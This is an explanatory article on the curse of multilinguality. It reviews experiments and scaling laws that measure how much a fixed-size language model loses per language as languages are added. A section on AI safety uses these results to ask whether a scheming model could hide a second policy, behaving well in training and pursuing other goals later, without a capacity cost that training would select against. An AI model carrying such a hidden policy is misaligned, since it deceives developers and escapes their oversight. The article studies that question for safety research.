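# The curse of multilinguality and what it suggests about the cost of a second policy in one network

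## What the curse of multilinguality is and why AI safety researchers might care

The curse of multilinguality is the fall in a language model's performance in each language when developers train a network of fixed size on more languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the effect in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained one model on Wikipedia text in seven languages (English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu) and a second model of the same size on a hundred languages, including those seven. They tested both on XNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average accuracy was 71.8% for the seven-language model and 67.7% for the hundred-language one. Guessing would score about 33%, so adding 93 languages reduced the margin over chance in the original seven by roughly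 a tenth.

Going from seven languages to fifteen improved the results, most of all for languages with little text of their own, and the losses came only after that. Explaining both the gains and the losses starts with how developers train such a model.

### How a multilingual model is trained

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Whatever the model learns has to be stored in these parameters. Developers choose the number of parameters before training starts, since memory and speed limit what they can run. A network's capacity is how much it can learn and store. Nobody measures capacity directly. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) built a Google translation system for 103 languages, and in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* they approximate capacity by the number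 of free parameters. Most of the later literature does the same.

The model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and fragments where it is rare. One of the usual ways to choose the fragments, described in *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024), is byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often. The resulting list of tokens is the vocabulary, and each entry has its own row of parameters. Multilingual models nearly always have one vocabulary for all their languages, because separate ones would together be enormous. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) calculates that 252 languages with 32,000 entries each would need 8.1 million entries and about a billion parameters, even with only 128 numbers per entry.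 Even a shared vocabulary can take up most of a model's parameters. The smaller version of XLM-R, the hundred-language model that Conneau and colleagues released, has 250,000 entries of 768 numbers each, which is about 192 million of its 270 million parameters.

In training, some models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, while others, including XLM-R, learn to fill in masked tokens. The training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, so worse predictions give a higher loss. With base-two logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2, and raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 1. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Loss never reaches zero because no model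 can predict text perfectly. The part that a larger model or more data could remove is called the reducible loss. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so for each language they evaluated, Chang and colleagues used the same tokenization across all the models they compared.

Training on many languages works in almost the same way as training on one. The developers pool the text, draw batches from the pool and apply every update to one set of parameters. XLM-R receives no label for the language of its input. The developers must also choose the data mixture, which is the share of the training text that comes from each language. The natural shares are very uneven. XLM-R's corpus holds 55.6 billion tokens of English and 141 million of Welsh, a ratio of nearly 400 to 1.

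Most developers flatten such ratios by temperature sampling. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses a version in which the chance of drawing a language is proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the size of its corpus and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural shares, and a very high one makes all languages nearly equal. XLM-R's setting corresponds to a temperature of about 3.3, which would turn the ratio of English to Welsh tokens into about 6 to 1. The drawback is that the model sees the same Welsh text many times.

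In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which gives a sense of the current scale. English made up 40% of the mixture, and 25 to 400 other languages made up the rest.

### Why performance can rise before it falls

Positive transfer is improvement in one language caused by training on another. Spanish text teaches a model much that is useful for Portuguese, and some of what it teaches (that texts have topics, that names recur) is useful for any language. Interference is deterioration in one language caused by training on another, whatever the mechanism. One possible cause is a conflict between updates, where the change that lowers the loss on French raises it on Russian. Another is capacity dilution, where each language does worse because it shares a fixed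 number of parameters with the others. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) traces dilution to an irreducible set of language-specific parameters. Each language needs some parameters of its own, however much it has in common with the others, and with enough languages the model runs out of parameters.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer and interference with a single score. They took the loss that a model reaches after training on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained a bilingual model on equal parts of the target language and a second language, and worked out how many tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, it has seen as much of the target language as the first model did, and the score is zero. Needing fewer tokens means positive transfer, and needing more means interference.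 The measure is appealing because it accounts for the half of the bilingual model's training spent on the second language.

Transfer and dilution both come from sharing one network among languages. Training a separate network for each language avoids interference, but a language with little text then gets no help from the others. Which effect is larger in a shared network depends heavily on how much text a language has. Chang and colleagues added a billion tokens from ten similar languages to the training data of small models. For a target language with only a million tokens, this helped about as much as adding 22% more text in that language. For a target language with a billion tokens, it hurt as much as removing 63% of the text. Their multilingual models had at most 45 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the direction of these effects is a safer guide than their magnitude.

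The training mixture also affects which language pairs gain and which lose. When Arivazhagan and colleagues sampled all their pairs equally, translation quality on pairs with little data was far better than that of dedicated two-language systems, but quality on pairs with plenty of data got much worse. Sampling in proportion to the available data preserved more of the quality on the large pairs but lost much of the gain on the small ones.

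This explains why performance rises and then falls as languages are added. The first languages added provide a lot that helps a language with little training data. Later ones mostly repeat it, but each still needs some parameters for its own words and grammar, so the gains level off while the dilution continues. The turning point can differ between languages. English may have little to gain, and average performance across languages can keep rising after performance in English has started to fall.

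### What changes when a language is added

The drop from 71.8% to 67.7% mixes the effect of dilution with other effects. Adding a language to a model of fixed size leaves fewer parameters per language. It also leaves less training text per language if the total amount of training stays the same, and fewer vocabulary entries per language if the vocabulary stays the same size. All three shrank in the 2019 comparison. The vocabulary had 150,000 entries throughout, which on an even split is about 21,000 per language for seven languages and 1,500 for a hundred. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* that the number of training steps was also the same, so the hundred-language model saw less text in each of the original seven.

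Only the reduction in parameters per language is a capacity problem. A shortage of text reflects the training budget, and longer training can fix it wherever more text exists. A shortage of vocabulary entries makes the tokenizer split a language into smaller, less informative pieces. Developers can fix that by enlarging the vocabulary. The new entries add parameters, but the problem was how the text was split, which is little evidence of how much the rest of the network could hold.

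Some of the decline remains when researchers hold the number of training examples per language and the vocabulary constant. Pfeiffer and colleagues increased the number of languages from 13 to 75 and trained for longer, so that each of the original 13 always supplied the same number of examples. All their models used XLM-R's vocabulary, so the entries for those 13 languages did not change either. The fully shared network still got worse as they added languages.

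In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) removed the vocabulary altogether by training on pictures of text. With the amount of data per language fixed, going from 4 languages to 16 lowered performance on the original four on all five of their benchmarks. Increasing the model's size from 86 million to 307 million parameters more than made up the loss. However, the batch size and learning rate rose along with the number of languages, so they may account for part of the decline. The study also had no large model trained on only the original four languages. Such a model might have done better still, so the recovery does not show that the twelve extra languages no longer lowered performance.

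The term "capacity" can be ambiguous in this literature. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), on models that convert informal spelling to standard spelling, reports that performance declines as languages are added, both when the training pool grows with each language and when its total size is capped. The paper uses "capacity" to cover fewer parameters per language, less exposure to each language and interference between their representations, and acknowledges that its design cannot separate these effects. Such a result puts an upper limit on the performance lost to sharing parameters but does not establish the actual loss.

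Researchers disagree about how large that loss is. Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse as they raised the number of languages in their models to 400. Longpre and colleagues, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, fitted a mild capacity penalty that positive transfer partly offsets. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that a fixed model size must leave "less space" for each language, and attribute the observed losses to real-world data and training conditions. The effect is clearest in small models, so it may not carry over to large ones.

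### The question from AI safety

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could hold two policies in the same weights, one that its developers see during training and another that takes over only under certain conditions. They worry most about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. One somewhat reassuring argument is that a second policy would use parameters and computation that could otherwise go towards the tasks on which developers train the model. A network without the second policy would then perform slightly better, so training would select against the hidden policy. This argument holds only if the difference in performance is large enough for training to act on.

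Researchers can't easily measure how much performance a model loses by holding a second policy if that policy, assuming it has one, is hidden. With languages, they know how many competences they have put into the network, can vary that number while holding the network's size fixed, and can measure what happens to each competence. They therefore need to find out how much performance a network of a given size loses when it gains one more competence, after accounting for text and vocabulary, and whether a second policy is enough like another language for that figure to apply.

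## Experiments that add languages to a model of fixed size

The most direct way to measure the curse is to fix the size of a network, train it on a growing list of languages and keep testing it on the same few. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2019 and 2023, which is long ago by the standards of the field, and most of their models were tiny compared with current ones. The experiments still supply the basic evidence that adding languages lowers performance on the test languages and that this loss shrinks as models grow.

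### Origins in machine translation

Each language pair in a translation system is a separate task, so translation researchers met the problem early. Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained single networks to translate between English and up to 102 other languages. Earlier systems had typically handled no more than seven. They weighed positive transfer between pairs against the limits of a network's capacity.

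In one experiment, Aharoni and colleagues trained networks of 93 million parameters on TED talks in 59 languages. One network learned to translate only out of English, into the other 58 languages, while a two-way network learned the 58 reverse directions too. On four languages with around 200,000 sentence pairs each, the out-of-English network averaged 27.7 on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The two-way network averaged 24.9. Both did better than networks trained on a single language pair, which averaged 22.6. Aharoni and colleagues suggested that English left too little capacity for the other target languages, because it was the target in half of the directions. However, only about half of the two-way network's training examples were translations out of English, so having less training on them could also explain the drop.

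Translation into English gave the opposite result. On the same four languages, the two-way network scored 32.4, against 29.4 for a network that translated only into English. The English sentences in the TED corpus overlap across language pairs, so the into-English network could memorize them. Aharoni and colleagues think the extra target languages kept the two-way network from doing the same. They then used a corpus without this overlap, with up to a million examples per pair, and networks of 474 million parameters. There the into-English network scored 31.0 and the two-way network 30.0. When data is scarce, extra tasks can apparently help a model for reasons that have little to do with similarity between languages.

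A few months later, Arivazhagan and colleagues presented a 103-language system trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs. Conneau and colleagues cite that work for the idea of capacity dilution, which they later tested in models that learn from plain text.

### From seven languages to a hundred

Conneau and colleagues trained test models on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. The models had the architecture of BERT-Base, a standard English model of the time, with 12 layers that represent each token as 768 numbers. By the paper's formula, each model had about 200 million parameters, 115 million of them in the vocabulary. They used the average results for English and French to represent languages with plenty of text, and those for Swahili and Urdu to represent languages with little.

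The seven-language model scored 82.3% on XNLI in English and 76.8% in French, but only 60.8% in Swahili and 62.3% in Urdu. Scores in Swahili and Urdu improved most when the number of languages rose to fifteen, but declined along with the rest as more were added. Training on CommonCrawl, a far larger collection of web pages, produced the same pattern.

Even the seven-language model scored lower in English than a model with the same architecture trained on English alone. The difference was 2.2 points with Wikipedia text, where the English-only model scored 84.5%, and 1.0 point with CommonCrawl text. In Urdu the seven-language model scored higher than the single-language one, by 5.0 points with Wikipedia text and 1.8 with CommonCrawl. Both differences were smaller with CommonCrawl, which provided more text to learn from. The English figures are easier to interpret, because the seven-language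 model learned the XNLI task from English examples only and had to carry it over to Urdu.

Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages, from 768 numbers per token for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one. If all parts of each layer widened in proportion, its layers had about 56% more parameters for more than four times as many languages, a much smaller increase than the languages would have needed if they had shared nothing. The 100-language model still lagged behind, although its layers were about 2.25 times their original size. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the fixed vocabulary. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the layers to keep the total number of parameters constant. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

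The match between the widened 30-language model and the 7-language model shows that a moderate increase in size can make up for the loss from adding languages. It doesn't show that the extra languages no longer hurt performance, because the comparison has no widened 7-language model, which would probably have improved as well.

Part of the loss may also come from the reduced exposure to each language described earlier. Conneau and colleagues showed that exposure matters by changing only the sampling rates in a 100-language model. Sampling languages with more training data more often improved performance on English and French and reduced it on Swahili and Urdu.

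### Measuring the cost in text

Chang and colleagues kept the model's exposure to one target language constant by leaving its text unchanged and adding text in other languages. If the target language had a billion tokens, the model went through them twice, whether or not it also trained on other languages. When the researchers added a billion tokens in other languages, they raised the number of training steps from 125,000 to 187,500.

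The experiments used 1,989 single-language models and 8,454 multilingual ones, in three sizes. The single-language models had between 4.6 and 29.5 million parameters, and the extra vocabulary brought the multilingual versions to between about 9 and 46 million. Models were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of the target language. All 252 languages had enough text for the smallest amount, but only 28 had enough for the largest. The added text always came from ten languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar, judged by syntax, geography and shared vocabulary.

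A change in loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Chang and colleagues converted each result into an amount of text. For a given language and model size, they took the single-language models and scored each on 500,000 tokens that it had not seen in training. The score is the average base-two logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token, minus the same average for the smallest model trained on a million tokens. They then fitted a curve to these scores:

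score = c − a · x^(−b)

Here x is the base-ten logarithm of the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are constants for that language and model size. They converted a multilingual model's score into a number of tokens by finding that score on the curve.

For an invented language with a = 72, b = 1 and c = 12, single-language models score 0 with 1 million tokens (x = 6), about 1.7 with 10 million, 3 with 100 million and 4 with 1 billion. If a multilingual model trains on the same billion tokens, plus a billion in other languages, and scores 3.6, solving 12 − 72/x = 3.6 gives x ≈ 8.57, or about 373 million tokens. The multilingual model predicts the language as well as a single-language model trained on 373 million tokens, so adding the other languages has the same effect as removing 63% of the language's text.

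That is the average loss given earlier for the largest models. In the smallest models the loss was 88%, so a billion tokens were as useful as about 120 million. Figures like these sound drastic partly because the curve is so flat at that end. In the invented example, losing 63% of the text lowers the score by only 0.4, less than half of what the model gained when its text went from 100 million to a billion tokens.

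Adding text from other languages helped languages that had only a million tokens of their own. In the best case, adding a hundred million tokens from similar languages helped the largest models as much as adding 33% more text in the target language. For dissimilar languages the equivalent was 22%, and in the smallest models it was only 12%. Adding ten million tokens made almost no difference, and adding a billion did no better than adding a hundred million. Adding a billion tokens hurt languages with ten million tokens of their own in all but the largest models, and it hurt languages with a hundred million or more in models of every size.

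When a target language had little text, added languages helped it more if they were similar to it, mainly in syntax. Syntactic similarity explained 24% of the variation in performance, and including geography and vocabulary raised this to only 26%. But when the target language had plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more damage than dissimilar ones, which Chang and colleagues call surprising. One possible reason is that the model has little left to learn about such a language from its relatives, while they compete with it for the same parameters.

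These results are better evidence than the 2019 curve that sharing a network lowers performance, because the text and tokenization of the target language stayed the same. Chang and colleagues attribute the loss to limited capacity, and the smaller losses in larger models support that explanation. But some of the difference between 88% and 63% may come from the conversion. The researchers found that extra text mainly helps larger models, so the curve for the smallest models is flatter and the same fall in score converts into a larger share of the text. The conversion is also imprecise. In tests on single-language models left out of the fit, the estimated number of tokens was typically off by a factor of about two, although those tests extrapolated further than the main results did.

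Capacity isn't the only possible cause. In the billion-token case, a third of the training steps went to other languages, and those updates may have undone some of what the model had learned about the target language. The experiment also goes from one language to eleven, so it doesn't show how much adding a single language hurts performance. Chang and colleagues also say that larger models are less likely to run into the capacity limits that seem to cause the curse.

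### What happens in larger models

The larger version of XLM-R had 550 million parameters. On GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, it scored about a point below RoBERTa, an English-only model with 355 million. In *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021) trained two bigger versions, XLM-R XL and XLM-R XXL, on the same hundred languages. The GLUE scores below are averages over five tasks. All the models learned the XNLI task from English examples.

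| Model | Parameters | Languages | GLUE | XNLI, English | XNLI, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 1 | 92.9 | 91.3 | – |
| XLM-R | 550 million | 100 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 73.9 |
| XLM-R XL | 3.5 billion | 100 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R XXL | 10.7 billion | 100 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 76.2 |

XLM-R XXL beat RoBERTa by 0.3 points on both English tests, with thirty times as many parameters. XLM-R XL, with ten times as many, matched RoBERTa on GLUE but was still behind on XNLI. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a RoBERTa as large as XLM-R XXL might beat it. Without such a model, we can't measure how much the other 99 languages lower the English performance of a network of 10.7 billion parameters. The results do show that a large enough multilingual model can match a much smaller English-only one in English. Size seems to have helped generally, since English gained 2.5 points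 and Swahili 2.3 between the 550-million and 10.7-billion-parameter models.

The two larger models differed from the 550-million model in more than size. To keep the amount of computation similar, Goyal and colleagues cut the batch size to a quarter and the number of updates from 1.5 million to 500,000, so the larger models trained on about 0.5 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the smaller one. They also changed where each layer normalizes its values, which made training more stable. The shorter training probably held the larger models back, and if so, the table understates the benefit of size.

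Goyal and colleagues did not compare an English-only model with a multilingual model of the same large size. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for models that match images with text. It uses CLIP, in which one network processes images, another processes captions, and training pushes the outputs for an image and its own caption together. The model can then classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. The paper compares English-only models with "worldwide" models, whose captions came from the whole web, at two sizes of image network, ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14. English made up 44% of the worldwide data, so 29 billion worldwide image-caption pairs contained about as many English pairs as the 13 billion used in English-only training. The scores below are all from English tests. ImageNet is a standard test of photo classification,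 and the last two columns are averages over collections of 26 and 37 tasks.

| Image network | Training pairs | ImageNet | 26 tasks | 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English, 13 billion | 79.5 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide, 29 billion | 78.8 | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | English, 13 billion | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide, 13 billion | 79.5 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide, 29 billion | 81.3 | 74.5 | 69.6 |

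Adding the other languages lowered all three scores for the smaller network, ViT-L/14, even though the number of English pairs stayed the same. All three scores rose for the larger ViT-H/14. Chuang and colleagues conclude that ViT-L/14 lacked the capacity for the extra data and that the curse no longer holds at the size of ViT-H/14. The English data also helped with the other languages, since the worldwide ViT-H/14 did better on the multilingual tests than a model trained on the non-English pairs alone.

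The fourth row shows how a design that changes the data per language can mislead. There ViT-H/14 saw only 13 billion worldwide pairs, so fewer than half as many English ones, and it again did worse than the English-only model. Anyone who had run only that version would have found a curse in ViT-H/14 and might well have attributed it to the network's limited capacity.

The model that escaped the curse also trained on 2.3 times as many pairs as its English-only counterpart, in batches 2.3 times as large. Batch size matters in this kind of training because the model learns to pick out the right caption from all the others in the batch. Larger batches can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller network had them too and still got worse. But Chuang and colleagues did not train an English-only ViT-H/14 for as long or with batches as large, so part of the English-only model's 0.9-point deficit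 on ImageNet may come from less training.

Data selection also had a large effect. In tests on a smaller network, they limited how often common concepts could appear in the training data. Setting that limit separately for each language, instead of using the English limit for all of them, raised the ImageNet score from 61.1% to 64.7%. That gain is about five times the 0.7 points that ViT-L/14 lost when the other languages were added. DatologyAI's *Turning the curse of multilinguality into a blessing with principled data curation* argues more generally that many reported losses come from poor data rather than limited capacity, though DatologyAI sells data curation and so has an interest in that conclusion.

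Two sizes of network are also too few to establish how the harm from adding languages changes with size. Scaling laws such as ATLAS are fitted to many more models for this purpose. An image-and-text model may also be an unusually easy case, because the non-English pairs add new photographs as well as new languages, and a network can learn to recognize a bicycle from a photograph whatever the language of the caption. Some of the gain on ImageNet may come from seeing more pictures, a benefit that a model trained only on text could not get.

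## Scaling laws for the cost of another language

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit the formula's constants to the results. Developers mostly use scaling laws to forecast how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. For the curse of multilinguality, a scaling law can measure how much less adding languages hurts larger models, and it can separate the loss due to limited parameters from the loss due to limited text.

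The standard formula for a model trained on one language, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The capacity term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.5, for example, halving the capacity term would take four times the parameters.

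Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula to English-only models and found L∞ = 0.67 and both exponents equal to 0.41. By their fit, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 42 billion tokens has a loss of roughly 0.91, of which about 0.07 is due to its limited size and 0.17 to its limited training text. Doubling the parameters would reduce the part due to size by a quarter and leave the rest unchanged.

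### Adding the number of languages to the formula

The study consisted of 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues used about 120 of the runs to study the curse directly, training models of 11 sizes on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. Every language in a mixture had the same number of tokens. Four of the mixtures had four languages each, including one of German, Spanish, French and Portuguese and one of Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. All the mixtures used the same vocabulary of 64,000 entries, so adding languages did not change how the model split the text.

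They then fitted a version of the formula that includes K, the number of languages:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

D now means tokens per language, so the total is K times D. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1 and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. The exponent φ describes how the capacity term changes as languages are added. Its fitted value of 0.11 is positive, so the network's limited size hurts performance in each language more when there are more languages, as capacity dilution would predict. The exponent ψ does the same for the data term. Its fitted value of −0.04 is negative, so a given amount of text in one language is slightly more useful when the model also trains on others, which is positive transfer.

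The formula accounts for at least 87% of the variation in loss, and separate fits for eight languages gave similar constants. But calling the first effect "capacity" is an interpretation. If updates for different languages conflict, and conflict more in small networks, φ would also include that damage.

### What sharing nothing would cost

An exponent of 0.11 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A natural comparison is the equal-partition baseline, in which the languages share nothing and each uses its own 1/K of the parameters. Each language would then do as well as it would alone in a network of N/K parameters. Putting N/K into the capacity term gives

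A/(N/K)^α = A·K^α/N^α

so φ would equal α. The ratio φ/α therefore shows how far a real network is from the baseline. It is 1 if the languages share nothing, and 0 if an extra language takes up no capacity at all.

The same ratio determines how many more parameters the model needs. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, N must grow by r^(φ/α) to keep the capacity term the same. Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model with four times as many languages needs the least computation to keep the same loss in each when it has 1.4 times the parameters and trains on 2.74 times the total tokens. Since 4^0.24 is about 1.4, φ/α is about 0.24. The tokens per language fall to 2.74/4, or 69% of what they were, so ψ/β is about −0.27.

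These two ratios determine the resources needed for any increase in the number of languages. In the table below, the compute column is the growth in parameters multiplied by the growth in total tokens. The figures for doubling match those in a January 2026 summary by Longpre and colleagues, and the row for fifty languages is calculated from the paper's rounded values.

| Growth in languages | Parameters, if nothing is shared | Parameters, fitted law | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Compute |
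|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 83% | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 69% | 3.8 times |
| 50 times (from 1 to 50) | 50 times | 2.6 times | 17 times | 34% | 44 times |

A network for fifty languages needs only 2.6 times the parameters of a network for one, so by this measure languages can share most of their parameters. The saving in compute is much smaller. The shared model takes 44 times the compute of a one-language model, compared with 50 times for fifty separate models, because the whole enlarged network processes every token in every language.

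The number of parameters needed to add a language also depends on how many languages are already there. Going from one language to two takes 18% more parameters, while going from fifty to fifty-one takes about 0.5% more, compared with 2% if languages shared nothing.

### Doubling the languages at a fixed size

The argument about a second policy concerns a network whose size the developers have already chosen, so the more relevant calculation keeps N fixed. Doubling K then multiplies the capacity term by 2^0.11, an increase of about 8%. If the developers also train for twice as long, each language keeps the same number of tokens and the data term falls by about 3%, since 2^(−0.04) is about 0.973.

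To combine these changes we need to know how much of the reducible loss each term contributes. Longpre and colleagues derive the shares for a model that reaches its loss with the least possible compute. The capacity term contributes β/(α+β) and the data term α/(α+β). Their values of φ and ψ, together with the two ratios above, imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. The capacity term is then about a quarter of the reducible loss, and doubling the languages multiplies the reducible loss by

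0.244 × 1.079 + 0.756 × 0.973 ≈ 0.999

The loss hardly changes because dilution raises it by about 2% and transfer lowers it by about as much. If the languages had shared nothing, the capacity term would have grown by 37% and the reducible loss by about 9%.

If the developers instead keep the total number of tokens fixed, each language gets half as much text. The data term then rises by about 8%, like the capacity term, so the reducible loss also rises by about 8%. Only about 2 percentage points of this increase come from the capacity term, and the rest comes from the shortage of text.

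These figures come from rounded values, but rounding has little effect on the near-cancellation. Doubling the number of languages while keeping the same model size and amount of text per language takes exactly twice the compute. According to the table, 1.96 times the compute is enough to keep the loss unchanged.

The cancellation depends on how long the model trains. With much more text than the compute-optimal amount, the data term shrinks and the capacity term makes up most of what is left. Transfer then helps little, and the rise from doubling the languages approaches the full 8%. Developers often train past the optimum because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of reversal in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They compared 590-million-parameter models trained on 12 languages and on 200, with equal numbers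 of tokens per language. The 200-language model predicted the 12 shared languages better early in training but worse later.

The exponents are less certain than reporting them to two decimal places implies. In other fits by Longpre and colleagues, α ranges from 0.26 for Swahili-only models to 0.64 for French-only ones, and from 0.16 to 0.21 for models trained on a mixture of 420 languages. Strictly, φ = 0.11 should be used only with the α from its own fit. But as a rough test of sensitivity, an α of 0.64 would mean that doubling the number of languages takes 13% more parameters, and an α of 0.20 would mean 46% more. Both increases are well below the 100% of the equal-partition baseline, but the second is more than three times the first.

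### Why larger models lose less

Under the fitted law, the loss that K languages add through the capacity term, compared with one language, is

A·(K^φ − 1)/N^α

With α at 0.45, making the network ten times as large reduces this penalty to about 35% of its original size. The factor by which parameters must grow to make up for the added languages, r^(φ/α), does not depend on N. Doubling the number of languages therefore takes 18% more parameters in a network of any size, which is 18 million for a network of 100 million and about 1.5 billion for one of 8 billion. The extra 1.5 billion parameters make up for a much smaller loss than the 18 million do, because each additional parameter helps less in a large network.

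Longpre and colleagues observed that the penalty falls with size. They plotted the increase in loss relative to a one-language model with the same number of parameters and total tokens, and found that enlarging the network reduced it more than adding text did. The constant 18%, by contrast, follows from the form of the equation. If every language needed a fixed number of its own parameters, those parameters would be a smaller share of a larger network, but an equation of this form could not represent that.

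Dag and colleagues tested the role of capacity in another way, with mixture-of-experts models. In these models, some layers hold several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters the model stores but barely changes the number it uses per token. The models used between 93 and 590 million parameters per token and stored up to 9.7 billion. With a single expert, going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 on average, at equal tokens per language. The rise was 0.065 with 4 experts, 0.032 with 16, and 0.014 with 32.

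So 32 experts removed 83% of the penalty. At one model size, Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds and got reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. The text per language and the computation per token barely changed, so this is good evidence that a shortage of storage causes much of the loss. The comparison cannot rule out that the experts also help by keeping conflicting updates apart.

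### Tests with two languages

The fitted law averages over languages. For individual pairs, Longpre and colleagues used the transfer score described earlier. In symbols it is

score = (2d − d₂)/d

where d is the one-language model's 42 billion tokens and d₂ is the bilingual model's total at the same loss. A score of −1 would mean that the bilingual model needed 126 billion tokens, or 63 billion in the target language instead of 42.

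Training a bilingual model with 2 billion parameters for every pair of 38 languages would have taken too much compute, so Longpre and colleagues measured between 80 and 90 scores directly and estimated the rest. To make the estimates, they took a model trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time and recorded how its loss on the other languages changed. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

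The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the average pair interferes even when the script is the same. The paper calls its plotted scores "normalized", which may refer only to the division by d. If so, a score of −0.23 means the bilingual model needed about 94 billion tokens instead of 84 billion, or 12% more text in the target language. A score of −0.39 means about 20% more. With the β implied above, the reducible loss is only about 1% higher in the first case and 2% higher in the second. The steeper data exponents in the one-language fits would make these increases somewhat larger.

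That is still worse than the fitted law, which predicts almost no change when a second language joins at equal tokens per language. One reason may be that the averages include languages such as Urdu and Pashto, which scored badly with every partner, while the smaller mixtures behind the fitted law consist mostly of languages with plenty of text. Individual pairs also vary a lot. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages. The correlation between a pair's scores in the two directions was only −0.11, so one score is no guide to the other.

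It is unclear how much similarity between languages matters. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps mainly because the languages then share vocabulary entries. Kesen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained models on pictures of text, so the models had no vocabulary, and adding languages in a script already in the training data did about as much harm as adding languages in new scripts. But Chang and colleagues found that similar languages did more damage than dissimilar ones when the target language had plenty of text, which suggests that similarity does matter.

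Larger models had better scores. Pairs that already helped each other gained modestly, and the scores of pairs that interfered in small models, such as English and Chinese, moved closer to zero. We would expect this from the fitted law, because the capacity penalty is smaller in a larger network, so the bilingual model needs less extra text to make up for it.

### Effective parameters in translation

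Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) got results much closer to the equal-partition baseline in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary. Most of the models learned two tasks, such as translating from English into German and into Chinese. To make capacity the main limit on performance, they used at least 600 million sentence pairs for each task and trained the models until they had almost stopped improving.

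Fernandes and colleagues varied p, the share of training examples that came from one task, from 5% to 95%. For each share they fitted a curve of the form

L = b·N^(−α) + L∞

Only b changed noticeably with p. Any changes in the exponent α and the floor L∞ were within the margin of error, so the lines for different shares were nearly parallel on a logarithmic plot of reducible loss against size.

Fernandes and colleagues could therefore define a task's effective number of parameters as the size of a single-task model that would reach the same loss. It equals N multiplied by (b₁/b_p)^(1/α), where b₁ is the value of b for a model trained on that task alone and b_p is its value at share p. Because the lines are parallel, a task effectively has the same fraction of the network at every size. This is better evidence for the constant proportional cost in the law of Longpre and colleagues than the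 law itself, because Fernandes and colleagues first fitted the exponents separately and found that they agreed.

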